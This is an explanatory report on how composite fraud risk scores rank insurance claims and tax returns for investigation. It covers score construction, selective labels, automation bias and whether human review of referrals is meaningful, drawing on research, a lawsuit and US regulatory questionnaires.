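# Human oversight of investigations prioritised by composite fraud risk scores

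## How a composite fraud score decides which cases people look at

Insurers, tax authorities and benefit agencies receive far more claims, returns and applications than their staff can examine. Many rank cases by a composite risk score, a single number that combines many indicators of possible fraud. Investigators then examine the highest-scoring cases. An indicator, or red flag, is a single observable fact, such as a claim made a week after the policy began, or a tax deduction that looks large relative to the income on the same return. Such facts are often present in honest people's cases too, so one indicator alone is weak evidence of fraud.

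A person usually makes the final decision on a scored case, and organisations that use scores present that person as the safeguard against the score's errors. How well this safeguard works depends on when in the process the person is involved and what they are given to review.

### From indicators to a referral

Insurers traditionally relied on rules written by experts. According to *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025), staff looked more closely at claims that triggered one or more rules and investigated them if that seemed worthwhile. Over the past few decades, insurers have supplemented or replaced these rules with statistical models.

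There are two common ways to turn indicators into a score. Specialists can set the weights by hand, so that an early claim adds 30 points and a missing receipt adds 10. Or a statistician can train a model on past cases with known outcomes, and let a fitting procedure choose the weights that best separate the frauds from the rest. Logistic regression is a standard model of this kind. It computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₖxₖ)))

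where each x is an indicator and each θ is its weight. The formula squeezes the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, which the insurer reads as a predicted probability of fraud.

The insurer ranks all cases by score and sets a cut-off for investigation, usually based on how many cases its investigators can handle. If they can handle 2,000, the cut-off is the score of the 2,000th case. A claimant whose score stays the same might go unexamined one year and face an investigation the next because the unit has hired more people.

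Cases above the line become referrals, which go to a reviewer (an adjuster, analyst, inspector or caseworker). The reviewer clears the case or takes it further, an investigation may follow, and someone records the outcome. The next version of the model is trained on these outcomes.

A referral is a decision to look at someone, but it is easy to confuse with a finding that the person committed fraud, partly because the score already feels like a conclusion. The referral itself also burdens the claimant, who waits for the money, finds documents and perhaps sits through an interview. Revelas and colleagues list staff time and unhappy customers as burdens on the insurer. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study made with the United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS), tracks the share of tax audits that end with no meaningful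 change to the tax bill. It does so because such an audit can seem unfair to a taxpayer who did nothing wrong and can harm that taxpayer's compliance in later years. Some of the harm from a bad score therefore happens before any reviewer reaches a decision.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims in a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, a base rate of 1 per cent. Investigators can take 2,000 cases, so they take the claims with the highest scores, and 400 of these are fraudulent. The hit rate, the share of investigated cases in which investigators find fraud, is 20 per cent.

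The score performs well, finding twenty times as many frauds as a random selection of 2,000 claims, which would contain about 20. But the insurer still refers 1,600 honest people, and 600 frauds fall below the cut-off, where nobody sees them. So many honest people are referred mainly because fraud is rare. Only 1.6 per cent of honest claimants are referred, but there are 99 of them for every dishonest one, so they outnumber the frauds among referred claims by four to one.

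Now add a reviewer who looks at all 2,000 referrals, clears half of the honest cases, and wrongly clears a tenth of the frauds.

| Stage | Fraudulent | Honest | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Referred because of the score | 400 | 1,600 | 20% |
| Still under suspicion after review | 360 | 800 | 31% |

The review has cleared 800 honest people and raised the hit rate by about half. It has also cleared 40 frauds, so the number missed has grown from 600 to 640. A perfect reviewer would clear all 1,600 honest cases and keep all 400 frauds, for a hit rate of 100 per cent, but would still miss the 600 frauds that were never referred. Reviewing referred cases can remove false positives (honest cases treated as suspect), but someone has to open files from below the cut-off to find false negatives (frauds that the score misses).

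### What gets lost in the sum

Take a simple hand-weighted score with three indicators, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Timing, meaning how soon the claim followed the start of the policy, has a weight of 0.5. The size of the claim has a weight of 0.3, and the claimant's history of earlier claims has 0.2. Consider two claims:

- Claim A has values of 100, 60 and 10, so its score is 50 + 18 + 2 = 70.
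- Claim B has values of 50, 90 and 90, so its score is 25 + 27 + 18 = 70.

Claim A was made almost as soon as the cover started, so an investigator would first check whether the damage was already there, using dated photographs and a call to the previous insurer. Claim B is a large loss from someone who has claimed often, so an investigator would begin with valuations, repair bills and the files on earlier claims. A reviewer who receives only the number 70 cannot tell which enquiry to start.

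The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for compiling country rankings, calls this problem compensability. In a weighted sum, a high value on one indicator makes up for a low value on another. The handbook's example has one country with values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another with 6, 6, 6 and 6. With equal weights, their sums are identical. If the compiler instead raises each value to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, the uneven country gets 2.14 and the even one gets 6. The same switch would give Claim A a score of 54 and Claim B a score of 67, so with a cut-off of 60, Claim A would no longer be referred.

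The OECD handbook states that weights "are essentially value judgements", whichever technique produces them. People make these judgements directly when they set points by hand, and indirectly when they choose which outcome a model should predict and which past cases it is trained on.

Adding up indicators can also count the same fact twice. Suppose an insurer gives points for a claim made soon after the policy began, then adds an indicator for customers who joined in the past three months. New customers mostly have new policies, so one fact now earns points twice. According to the handbook, if two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing gets a weight of w₁ + w₂. The usual response is to test for correlation, then drop one of the correlated pair or reduce its weight. The handbook cautions against doing this mechanically, since closely correlated indicators can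 still measure different things. In its example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and it leaves open whether to treat them as one indicator or two. Because of double counting, a reviewer can mistake five red flags in a file for five separate reasons for suspicion when there are only two.

People may also misread the score as a probability. A score of 70 out of 100 does not mean a 70 per cent chance of fraud. In the worked example, the average referred case had a 20 per cent chance, whatever scores the cases had been given. Scores can be converted into probabilities only after someone has compared past scores with past outcomes.

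Even a score between 0 and 1 can misstate the probability of fraud. Because fraud is rare, modellers often resample the training data to make the two classes more equal, which Revelas and colleagues list as a standard technique. Suppose a model trained on half fraudulent and half honest claims gives a claim a score of 0.7. That score corresponds to odds of 7 to 3 if fraud and honesty are equally common. Among the insurer's actual claims the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 7 to 297, or a probability of about 2.3 per cent. This correction is routine for a statistician, but a reviewer who sees 0.7 on a screen cannot tell whether anyone made it.

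### Outcomes exist only where someone looked

In the worked example, 2,000 of the 100,000 claims have a known outcome at the end of the year. The organisation learns the truth only about the cases it chose to investigate, which is known as the selective labels problem.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a microlending company that wanted to test a model against its loan officers. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved. It could therefore check whether borrowers defaulted when the model would have rejected a loan the officers approved, but not when the model would have approved a loan the officers rejected. Insurers and tax authorities have a similar gap, because they find out when a referred case was honest but seldom when an unreferred case was fraudulent.

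Outcomes can also be missing for the cases classified as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes a setting in which practitioners never verify these cases, while the cases they let through eventually turn out to be fraudulent or not. It warns that the resulting label errors carry forward over time and can make unfairness between groups worse. An accuracy figure for a fraud model therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases had known outcomes.

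Retraining turns the gap into a feedback loop. If the modeller labels uninvestigated claims as honest, the 600 missed frauds enter the training data as honest claims, and the next model will tend to give similar claims low scores again. If the modeller leaves uninvestigated claims out, the next model is trained only on the kind of claim that the old model scored highly. In both cases, the 40 frauds that reviewers wrongly cleared are also labelled honest.

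Revelas and colleagues simulated this loop. Their artificial claims had two characteristics, each between 0 and 1, and the true weight of each was 1. The simulated insurer started from a wrong guess (weights of 2 and 1) and updated it after each of 1,000 investigations, and the researchers repeated this 50 times. When the insurer always investigated the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, it always chose claims with both characteristics at their maximum. The chance of fraud in such a claim depends only on the sum of the two weights, so the insurer could not distinguish weights of 1 and 1 from weights of 1.5 and 0.5, however many of these claims it investigated, and its estimates settled on wrong values.

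The researchers then let the insurer draw claims at random in proportion to their predicted probability, so that a claim at 0.4 was four times as likely to be drawn as a claim at 0.1. The estimates now converged on the true weights. This evidence comes from a toy model with an endless supply of identical top-scoring claims, which no real insurer has. The researchers conjecture a general condition for correct learning but do not prove it.

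Selecting only the highest scores did less harm in a test on real tax data. Henderson and colleagues took IRS audits of randomly selected returns from 2006 to 2014 and replayed several ways of choosing 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. Always picking the highest predictions recovered $43.6 million over the period, against $12.7 million for random choice, and none of the alternatives clearly beat it. It also left fewer audits without a result, 36.5 per cent against 53.1 per cent. Its performance held up perhaps because noisy predictions and yearly changes in the returns happened to supply enough variety. The main harm was to the estimate of average underpayment across all taxpayers, which was wrong by 16.4 per cent. A method that drew returns at random, but gave riskier ones a higher chance of selection, recovered $41.5 million and cut that error to 0.4 per cent. The researchers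 caution that a larger population and budget might need more deliberate exploration.

The remedy is for investigators to examine a random sample of cases in full, whatever their scores, as a comparison. The IRS selects about 15,000 returns a year this way and trains its main audit score on those returns rather than on audits the score prompted.

Few organisations like such samples because they take up investigators' time and subject honest people to investigation. If the insurer in the worked example investigated 1,000 random claims from the 98,000 below the cut-off, it would expect to find about six frauds. That would suggest roughly 600 missed frauds in total, though with so few finds the true figure could plausibly be anything from 200 to 1,300. The sample would use half a year's investigating capacity, and about 994 honest people would be investigated though nothing in their files had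 prompted it. Critics of the IRS programme object to the same burden on compliant taxpayers. Without such a sample, though, the insurer cannot tell whether it misses 600 frauds a year or 6,000.

### What the score does to the reviewer

The worked example assumed a reviewer who judges each file on its merits. Psychologists have long had reason to doubt that people do this once a machine has given its answer. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's output despite available evidence that should cast doubt on it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting errors into commission errors, where someone follows wrong advice, and omission errors, where someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no alert. An adjuster makes a commission error by pursuing a high-scoring claim despite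 a receipt that explains the red flag, and an omission error by approving a low-scoring claim with an altered invoice in the file.

Wrong suggestions from software can greatly reduce accuracy, even among specialists doing their own job. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The review reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. However, reading mammograms differs from assessing insurance claims, and the researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust.

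People may also reject a system's suggestions on principle. CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, calls this aversion bias and notes that human intervention can make results worse with either this or automation bias.

Reviewers often cannot tell why a case scored as it did, for three reasons. First, an agency may withhold the weights so that fraudsters cannot learn to work around them, and sometimes withholds them from its own staff. Second, the model may be too complex for anyone to follow by reading it, as with a random forest, which averages the output of hundreds of branching decision trees. Third, the reviewer's screen may show the total but leave out the inputs, which makes even a simple formula opaque. Each problem needs a different remedy. Publishing the source code of a random forest, for example, would help an inspector very little.

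There are two main ways to explain a score. The first is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough that its formula is the explanation. The three-indicator score above is one example, since Claim A's 70 is the sum of 50 for timing, 18 for size and 2 for history. The seven-step score that Senegal's tax administration tried with its inspectors is another. Revelas and colleagues count explainable coefficients as an advantage of logistic regression.

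When a model is too complex to read, people add feature attribution afterwards to list which inputs pushed a score up or down, and by how much. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. SHAP divides the difference between a case's score and the average score among the inputs, by averaging each input's effect over all the combinations of other inputs it could join. TreeInterpreter follows a case down each decision tree and credits each split with the change it makes to the score. The output looks much like the breakdown of Claim A, but it comes from a separate calculation, and two methods can divide the same score differently. Either kind of explanation can show a reviewer that timing drove the score, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the damage came before the policy.

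### Four questions about any review

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found seven that ask for "meaningful" human input, none of which defines it precisely. Together, the seven suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without relying on the algorithm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adds that human involvement is "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of decisions, and argues that when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect still automated.

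Human review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result from the score, and sometimes does. The law has its own tests, but four questions do much to show whether a particular review is meaningful in practice. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) indicates what good answers would look like.

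A reviewer may see the score alone, the score with reasons, or the whole file. In blind review, the reviewer does not see the score, which removes its influence on their judgment but also any useful information it carried. The checklist calls for a plain-language account of the system's logic or of the reasoning behind each decision.

Some reviewers can close a case on their own authority, while others can only add a note to it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends writing the power to override into the reviewer's job description and setting a maximum workload per shift, since a reviewer with three minutes per file can't use that power in practice.

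If the reviewer almost never disagrees with the score, that suggests a rubber stamp. A very high rate of disagreement is also a bad sign, and the checklist advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human correction to work. The rate does not show whether the disagreements were right. The reviewer in the worked example cleared 840 of 2,000 cases, or 42 per cent. Clearing 42 per cent of cases at random would give the same rate, but would release about 168 frauds instead of 40 and leave the hit rate at 20 per cent.

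The checklist proposes that organisations record and analyse every override, sample the decision logs (it mentions 10 per cent), commission independent audits, and plant known anomalies to see whether reviewers notice them. It is a voluntary self-assessment form, so it reflects a regulator's view of sensible practice rather than evidence of what has worked. For fraud scores, the sample would have to include cleared cases and some that were never referred. An auditor who opens only the files that ended in a finding of fraud will miss the 40 frauds that the reviewer cleared and the 600 that no one opened.

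## Insurance claims: from lists of red flags to a referral score

Two people usually look at a suspicious claim before an insurer refuses to pay it. An adjuster, or claim handler, works out what happened, what the policy covers and how much the insurer owes, and settles most claims without suspecting fraud. When something looks wrong, the adjuster passes the claim to a special investigation unit (SIU), whose staff interview witnesses, check records and collect evidence.

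### How a claim reaches the investigators

Commonwealth Automobile Reinsurers' *Private Passenger Claims Performance Standards* (2026) requires insurers that serve Massachusetts's high-risk drivers to keep an SIU of experienced, salaried staff, with at least one full-time employee who works mainly on fraud. Insurers must also promptly refer every motor claim with a suspicion of fraud to the unit. Adjusters may disagree about how much suspicion justifies a referral, but a score lets the insurer set one threshold for all of them.

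Richard Derrig, who spent much of his career researching fraud for Massachusetts insurers, set out a typical sequence for handling claims in slides for the Casualty Actuarial Society (2010). After an initial review, the claim gets a first fraud score. If the score is low, the adjuster settles the claim, and if it is high, the special investigation unit (SIU) takes over. If the score is in between, someone resolves the open questions and the claim gets a second score.

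People therefore exercise judgement before the score is calculated as well as after. Many indicators in an injury claim exist only because an adjuster wrote them down, for instance that the claimant seemed evasive or that the injury seemed too serious for such a small dent in the car.

### PRIDIT: finding weights without known frauds

Adjusters traditionally worked from a list of red flags and judged for themselves how much weight to give each one. In the 1990s and early 2000s, Derrig, Herbert Weisberg, Patrick Brockett and colleagues tried to turn such lists into scores for motor injury claims. Injuries are hard to assess because an insurer cannot inspect pain as it can vehicle damage. Faked injury claims predate motor insurance. Derrig (2002), in *Insurance Fraud*, describes organised fakers in the late nineteenth century who feigned paralysis and collected up to $500 per fall from American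 railway companies.

Logistic regression needs past claims with known outcomes. *Fraud Classification Using Principal Component Analysis of RIDITs* (Brockett, Derrig and Golden, 2003) proposed a method for insurers without such claims. Its name, PRIDIT, combines "principal component" with RIDIT, a way of scoring ordered categories that the epidemiologist Bross published in 1958 for medical data such as degrees of paleness.

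The modeller first arranges the possible answers to each question from most to least suspicious. Each answer then becomes a number. Golden, Brockett and colleagues (2019), in *aPRIDIT Unsupervised Classification with Asymmetric Valuation of Variable Discriminatory Worth*, give the formula, which in words is

B = (share of cases with a more suspicious answer) − (share of cases with a less suspicious answer)

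Suppose the question is how likely it is that the reported accident caused the injury, with five answers from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". In Golden and colleagues' example, 20, 25, 30, 20 and 5 per cent of cases fall into the five categories. Each answer's score is the share of cases with a more suspicious answer minus the share with a less suspicious one. "Extremely unlikely" is the most suspicious answer and gets the lowest score, 0 − 0.80 = −0.80. The other four get −0.35, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.95. Numbering the answers from 1 to 5 would have made the steps between them equal, which nobody has grounds to assume.

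With yes-or-no flags, the formula makes rare flags count for more. If 10 per cent of claims have a flag, a yes scores −0.9 and a no scores 0.1. If half of claims have it, a yes scores only −0.5.

The weights come next. Take ten injury claims and three flags:

- A: nobody independent saw the accident.
- B: treatment began more than a week later.
- C: the claimant has made an injury claim before.

Each flag is present in four of the ten claims, so a yes gets −0.6 and a no gets 0.4.

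| Claims | Flags present | Total with equal weights | PRIDIT score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | A, B, C | −1.8 | −1.00 |
| 3 | A, B | −0.8 | −0.67 |
| 4 | A | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 5 | B | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| 6 and 7 | C | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | none | 1.2 | 0.67 |

The modeller starts with a weight of 1 for every flag and adds up each claim's three numbers to get the totals in the third column. To measure how closely a flag follows the total, the modeller multiplies the flag's number by the total in each claim and adds up the results for all ten claims. This gives 4.2 for A, 4.2 for B and 3.2 for C. The modeller uses these figures as the new weights, works out new totals and repeats the process. Relative to A, the weight of C drops from 1 to 0.76, then 0.64, then 0.58, and settles at 0.5. Scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the final weights are ⅔ for A, ⅔ for B and ⅓ for C.

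Statisticians call the resulting weighted sum the first principal component. It spreads the claims out more than any other weighted sum with weights scaled in this way. Flags A and B get larger weights than C because they occur together in three claims, while C occurs with each of them in only two. A plain count of flags would have tied claims 4, 5, 6 and 7, but the PRIDIT score ranks claims 6 and 7 as less suspicious than claims 4 and 5.

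The method does not require knowing which of the ten claims was fraudulent, because the modeller assumes that every indicator is related to fraud, and hence that what the indicators have in common is fraud. Golden and colleagues call it critical that the answers to every question be ordered from more to less suspicious.

However, the indicators may occur together for reasons unconnected with fraud. Claimants without a regular doctor tend to start treatment late. If they also tend to live in places where bystanders are reluctant to give statements, flags A and B will occur together, and the calculation will still give those flags the highest weights.

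PRIDIT also worsens the double counting described in the previous section. If B were a second wording of A, present in the same four claims, C's weight would fall from half of A's to about a third, because the duplicate flags always occur together. Someone who knows what the flags mean has to remove duplicates before the calculation.

A claim's score also depends on the other claims in the batch. If a fraud ring files hundreds of similar claims, its flags become common, and the value assigned to a yes on those flags moves closer to zero.

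The 2019 version of the method addresses a different weakness, that a yes and a no to the same question may not be equally informative. Having staged an accident before is strong evidence against a claimant, but never having been caught doing so is only weak evidence in their favour. Golden and colleagues tried this version on Spanish consumers who had filed fraudulent insurance claims. Elias and Lieberthal (2018) applied PRIDIT to claims on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people.

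### Agreement with the experts

Brockett and colleagues report that PRIDIT sorted motor injury claims more cheaply than adjusters or investigators could, "but with similar outcomes". That is a respectable result for a method that does not use confirmed cases of fraud, and it means that the flags, properly weighted, contain much of the information the experts were reacting to.

A score's agreement with expert judgement is better evidence that it detects fraud when the experts agree more with each other. Suppose an adjuster and an investigator each flag 20 of the same 100 claims, and 10 of these overlap. They agree on 80 of the 100 claims, but each would clear half of the claims the other flagged. If both had picked their 20 at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. A score that matches the adjuster on 80 claims would therefore do as well as the investigator, which is only about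 12 claims better than chance.

Brockett and colleagues also suggest that insurers could validate other models by comparing them with PRIDIT's weights. This can catch a badly built model, but an insurer that relied on it would never find out which claims were fraudulent. It would be checking the model against PRIDIT, and PRIDIT against the opinions of the insurer's own staff.

### Models trained on suspicion

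Insurers seldom have to prove fraud, because an adjuster who doubts a claim can offer less money and the claimant may accept it. When a claim is settled this way, nobody establishes whether the suspicion was right. Derrig and Weisberg (2004), in *Determinants of Total Compensation for Auto Bodily Injury Liability Under No-Fault*, studied how suspicion of fraud, investigation and negotiation affect what claimants receive.

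Insurers and their trade bodies often put fraud at about 10 per cent in property and casualty insurance, an estimate based on adjusters' impressions. *Misinformation About Insurance Fraud* (Rutgers Center for Risk and Responsibility, 2024) traces it to interviews with claims adjusters in the late 1980s. Formal referrals are far rarer. In 2012, US insurers reported 116,268 questionable claims to the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an industry body, out of more than 70.5 million, or about one in 600 (Insurance Journal, 2013). The two figures measure different things, and the true rate could lie between them or outside them.

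Modellers who want to train on outcomes therefore use stand-ins for fraud. Derrig's slides list four, from a database of Massachusetts injury claims for accidents between 1995 and 1997:

- the insurer requested an independent medical examination;
- the examination was successful;
- the adjuster referred the claim to the SIU;
- the SIU referral was successful.

Two of these record only what an employee decided to do. A model trained on SIU referrals predicts which claims an adjuster would refer, and it can be very accurate at this even if the adjusters were wrong about half the claims they referred.

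The proxies for a successful investigation are also flawed. When Commonwealth Automobile Reinsurers evaluates an SIU, it checks the accuracy of the "Saved Amount" in each case, among other things. For the medical part of a motor claim, it generally tells insurers to base this amount on the total medical bills. If the claimant never submitted any bills, the insurer reports its current reserve, the money it had set aside for the claim. The entry could therefore be the same whether a fraudster withdrew when the questions started or an honest claimant gave up on the paperwork. These rules are for evaluating investigators' work, and the amount becomes a label only if a modeller uses it as one, but it is tempting to use because every case has it.

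Referral counts also change for reasons that are hard to identify. Questionable claims in Massachusetts rose by about a third, from 1,768 in 2011 to 2,346 in 2012. Fraud may have increased, or insurers may have become more willing to report it. A model trained on those two years would treat the rise as more fraud in either case.

Some commercial products are designed to learn from investigators' behaviour. *The critical role fraud scenarios play in advanced analytics*, published in 2020 by the data company Verisk about its own approach, describes turning investigators' actions into targets for a model to predict, such as whether the special investigation unit reviewed or accepted a case. The inputs are combinations of red-flag rules. In Verisk's example, an injury claim scores highly because people in it also appear in other claims associated with a fraud-ring investigation, there was an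 earlier injury claim, and there are links to four or more claims in the database. The first rule relies on an investigation that may or may not have found a ring. The second and third can count some of the same history twice.

Verisk also says that a strong combination of rules at the first review generally leads to further investigation, and that combinations which correlate with past investigative outcomes make good inputs. Together, these make the process circular, because a rule that fires prompts an investigation, and the investigation then counts as evidence that the rule predicts well.

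The choice of label matters a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. Two towns each produce 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent. Adjusters distrust Northtown and refer 200 of its claims, but only 50 from Southtown. Within each town they choose no better than chance, so the SIU receives 4 fraudulent claims from Northtown and 1 from Southtown, and identifies all five.

| What the modeller counts as fraud | Northtown | Southtown |
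| --- | --- | --- |
| Any referral, among all claims | 20% | 5% |
| Fraud found, treating unreferred claims as honest | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Fraud found, among referred claims only | 2% | 2% |
| Fraud found or payment reduced, among referred claims only | about 22% | about 22% |

With either of the first two labels, Northtown looks four times as fraudulent as Southtown, though the towns are identical. Restricting the data to investigated claims removes the false difference here because the adjusters chose claims at random within each town. Real adjusters don't choose at random, so the restriction would only partly help. The last row assumes that a fifth of the honest people under investigation accept a lower payment to end it. The apparent hit rate is then eleven times higher, and about nine in ten of the "hits" are honest claimants.

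A reviewer who has to confirm a high score on a Northtown claim opens the file, sees the features that made earlier colleagues suspicious, and finds them suspicious too. The score largely summarises what those colleagues thought in past years, and the reviewer has probably had the same training and read the same list of red flags. The agreement between score and reviewer is therefore not independent confirmation, although it looks like it. If the reviewer refers the claim, the next model will be trained on that referral as well.

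High agreement between reviewers and such a score is therefore poor evidence that either is right. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because a model trained on referrals can correctly predict what most adjusters would do with a claim and still be wrong about the claimant. An insurer can help by recording suspicion, reduced payment and proven fraud in separate fields, so that modellers know which one they are predicting. It can also have investigators write down their own assessment before seeing the score.

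### What Dutch insurers showed their claim handlers

By 2023 some Dutch insurers were using machine-learned scores, but they differed on how much to tell the people who use the scores. The evidence comes from *The Role of Explainable AI in Fraud Detection of Insurance Claims* (van den Berg, Gerlings and colleagues, 2023), a project of Hogeschool Utrecht, Copenhagen Business School and the Dutch Association of Insurers. The researchers interviewed five experts from four organisations about non-life insurance claims.

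The process resembled the one in Massachusetts. The insurer's system checked each claim against shared industry databases for double claims and earlier fraud. Some claims then went straight to payment and others to a claim handler, who could pass them to a fraud investigator. Insurers that used machine learning used it mainly for this sorting. One insurer combined its model with business rules. Most firms avoided deep learning, partly because the managers who had to approve a model wanted to understand it. One executive said that manual checks could become four times as efficient as the earlier random checks, but the study did not measure this.

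At one insurer, the handler saw a rating of high, medium or low with three to five lines of explanation in plain language. These might include an instruction to look at a particular invoice, or a note that an address had appeared in another claim. The data scientists wrote these lines because SHAP and LIME plots confused people outside their field.

Elsewhere, investigators received what an ethicist at one organisation called "a clean slate". The score decided which files came first, but investigators did not see the factors behind it and did their own research from scratch. The organisation feared that a list of suspicious factors would bias their judgement. The review was still not blind because, as the ethicist admitted, investigators know that someone has registered the file as possible fraud. To make it blind, an insurer would have to mix in ordinary claims without identifying them.

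Both arrangements have advantages. Reasons save time, and a handler can check them, for example by seeing whether the address appears in another claim. But if the model learned from earlier suspicion, its reasons are the things that made earlier handlers suspicious, and a handler who checks them one by one may never look for evidence that would clear the claimant. According to technical literature cited in the study, SHAP produces very similar explanations for true and false positives because the model has classed both as positive, which is a reason not to rely on explanations alone. Experiments with payment-fraud analysts, described in a later section, have tested whether explanations improve decisions.

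The managers knew about automation bias, though they did not use the term. One wanted to stop investigators from trusting the model "just because the model says so". The head of anti-fraud at the same insurer said that it trained handlers to keep looking for schemes that were new to the model. The company also wanted handlers to report any fraud they found in low-scoring claims so that it could correct the model. Collecting these reports takes little effort, but they give only patchy information about false negatives because nobody looks at the claims that the system pays automatically.

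Some investigators with 30 years' experience, in turn, distrusted the model and saw no reason to follow it. The executive quoted above welcomed some of this distrust because sceptics found faults that the developers could fix.

The study describes an insurer that had kept certain attributes, such as those revealing ethnicity, out of its model. Using a bias-detection tool, the insurer found that marital status carried some of the same information, because one possible answer was "married outside of the Netherlands". It reduced the field to yes or no. This fault would have been hard to find by reviewing single files, because a handler would have had no reason to object to that answer in one claim, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of claims.

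All five interviewees were managers, and van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have a rosy view of their firms and may not know what handlers struggle with. The researchers recorded what companies intended, but did not observe anyone reviewing a claim or count how often handlers overruled a score.

### *Huskey v. State Farm*

The US lawsuit *Huskey v. State Farm* is based on a comparison across many claims. Two Black homeowners allege that State Farm, a large home and motor insurer, used racially biased algorithms to handle claims. They want to represent other policyholders in a class action.

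The statistical case draws on a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of roughly 800 white and Black homeowners with State Farm policies. Black Belt News Network reports that the survey found "large and statistically significant" differences between the two groups in how long payment took, how much paperwork a claim needed and how often policyholders had to deal with State Farm's representatives.

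These are all burdens of closer scrutiny, not refusals to pay. Suppose a score sends more Black homeowners for extra checks, and careful reviewers then clear every honest one. The approval rates for the two groups could end up equal, but the difference in delay and paperwork would remain, because a reviewer at the end of the process cannot undo the weeks of waiting.

However, a survey of customers cannot show where in the process a difference arises. It could come from a fraud score, from adjusters' own judgement, or from differences in the kind of damage, the size of the claims or where the homeowners live. Separating these explanations would require the insurer's records of each claim's score, the extra checks that followed and the outcome.

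State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case. In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall of the federal court in northern Illinois dismissed only part of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023). She held that the homeowners had plausibly alleged a connection between State Farm's policy and the racial disparities. She dismissed some of their claims under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against discrimination in housing, because they had not shown how the alleged discrimination damaged their property. At this stage, a US court takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and asks whether they would add up to a violation. The ruling therefore did not decide whether State Farm's algorithms were biased, or what part its adjusters played.

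### What US regulators ask about the person in the loop

State regulators can demand records that private plaintiffs struggle to obtain. In the United States each state supervises its own insurers, and the states coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which states can issue to the companies they supervise. It centres on a programme of controls that each insurer sets up for its AI systems. These controls should be stronger where a system has more influence over consumers or acts with more autonomy.

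The NAIC has since been developing a questionnaire to help examiners find out what insurers do in practice. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing it in March 2026. The draft published at the end of August, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement (NAIC, 2026), has a separate row for fraud, waste and abuse in its inventory of AI systems. For systems with a direct impact on consumers, insurers must discuss whether there is a human in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the company finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question is useful because an insurer that introduces a score and dismisses half its adjusters also changes how long the rest can spend on each file.

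The insurer also has to choose one of three descriptions for each high-risk model. "Automation" means the model works without human intervention, "augmentation" means it suggests an answer to a human decision-maker, and "support" means it provides information without suggesting a decision or action. Only automation and augmentation count as having direct consumer impact.

A referral score does not fit neatly into this scheme. An insurer could call a score of 82 support, because it is information that a person decides how to use, or augmentation, because everyone in the office knows that anything over 80 goes to the SIU. The definition of direct consumer impact adds to the doubt, because its examples are final outcomes such as denying or settling a claim, and a referral is neither. Insurers that choose "support" would leave their fraud scores out of the columns that regulators are most likely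 to follow up. A regulator could settle the matter by asking what share of claims above the cut-off the insurer actually refers, since a share of 98 per cent would mean that the score does more than inform the decision.

The scope of the questionnaire was already in dispute in December 2025. A trade association for insurers asked regulators to concentrate on systems that could affect consumers or an insurer's finances, and on systems that act without human involvement, according to minutes of a meeting that month published by NAIC (2025). Another pointed out that the tool had previously left out generalised linear models, the family of statistical models that includes logistic regression, and asked for definitions of "support", "augment" and "automate". The August draft includes those definitions and counts generalised linear models in a separate column. An insurer that uses a logistic regression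 fraud score therefore has to report it along with newer systems if the score has a direct impact on consumers or a material financial impact.

States can shorten or adapt the questionnaire. Insurers' answers will be confidential, so claimants will not learn from them how their own insurer reviews suspicious claims. The pilot was due to run through September, and the NAIC planned to adopt a final version at its national meeting in November 2026.

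At the working group's August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, suggested a more demanding test. An insurer that relies on human oversight should be able to give an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process, and the reviewer should have enough information, time and authority to question the result. This test is better than asking whether a reviewer exists, but a company with 10,000 referrals a year could find one example even if its staff approved nearly everything. The number of referrals that the SIU sent back, and what later happened to those claims, would be better evidence.

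Imsirovic also said that when he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. He hears most of this in conversation and had not seen much documentation.

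## United States tax audits: a confidential score and the choice of what to predict

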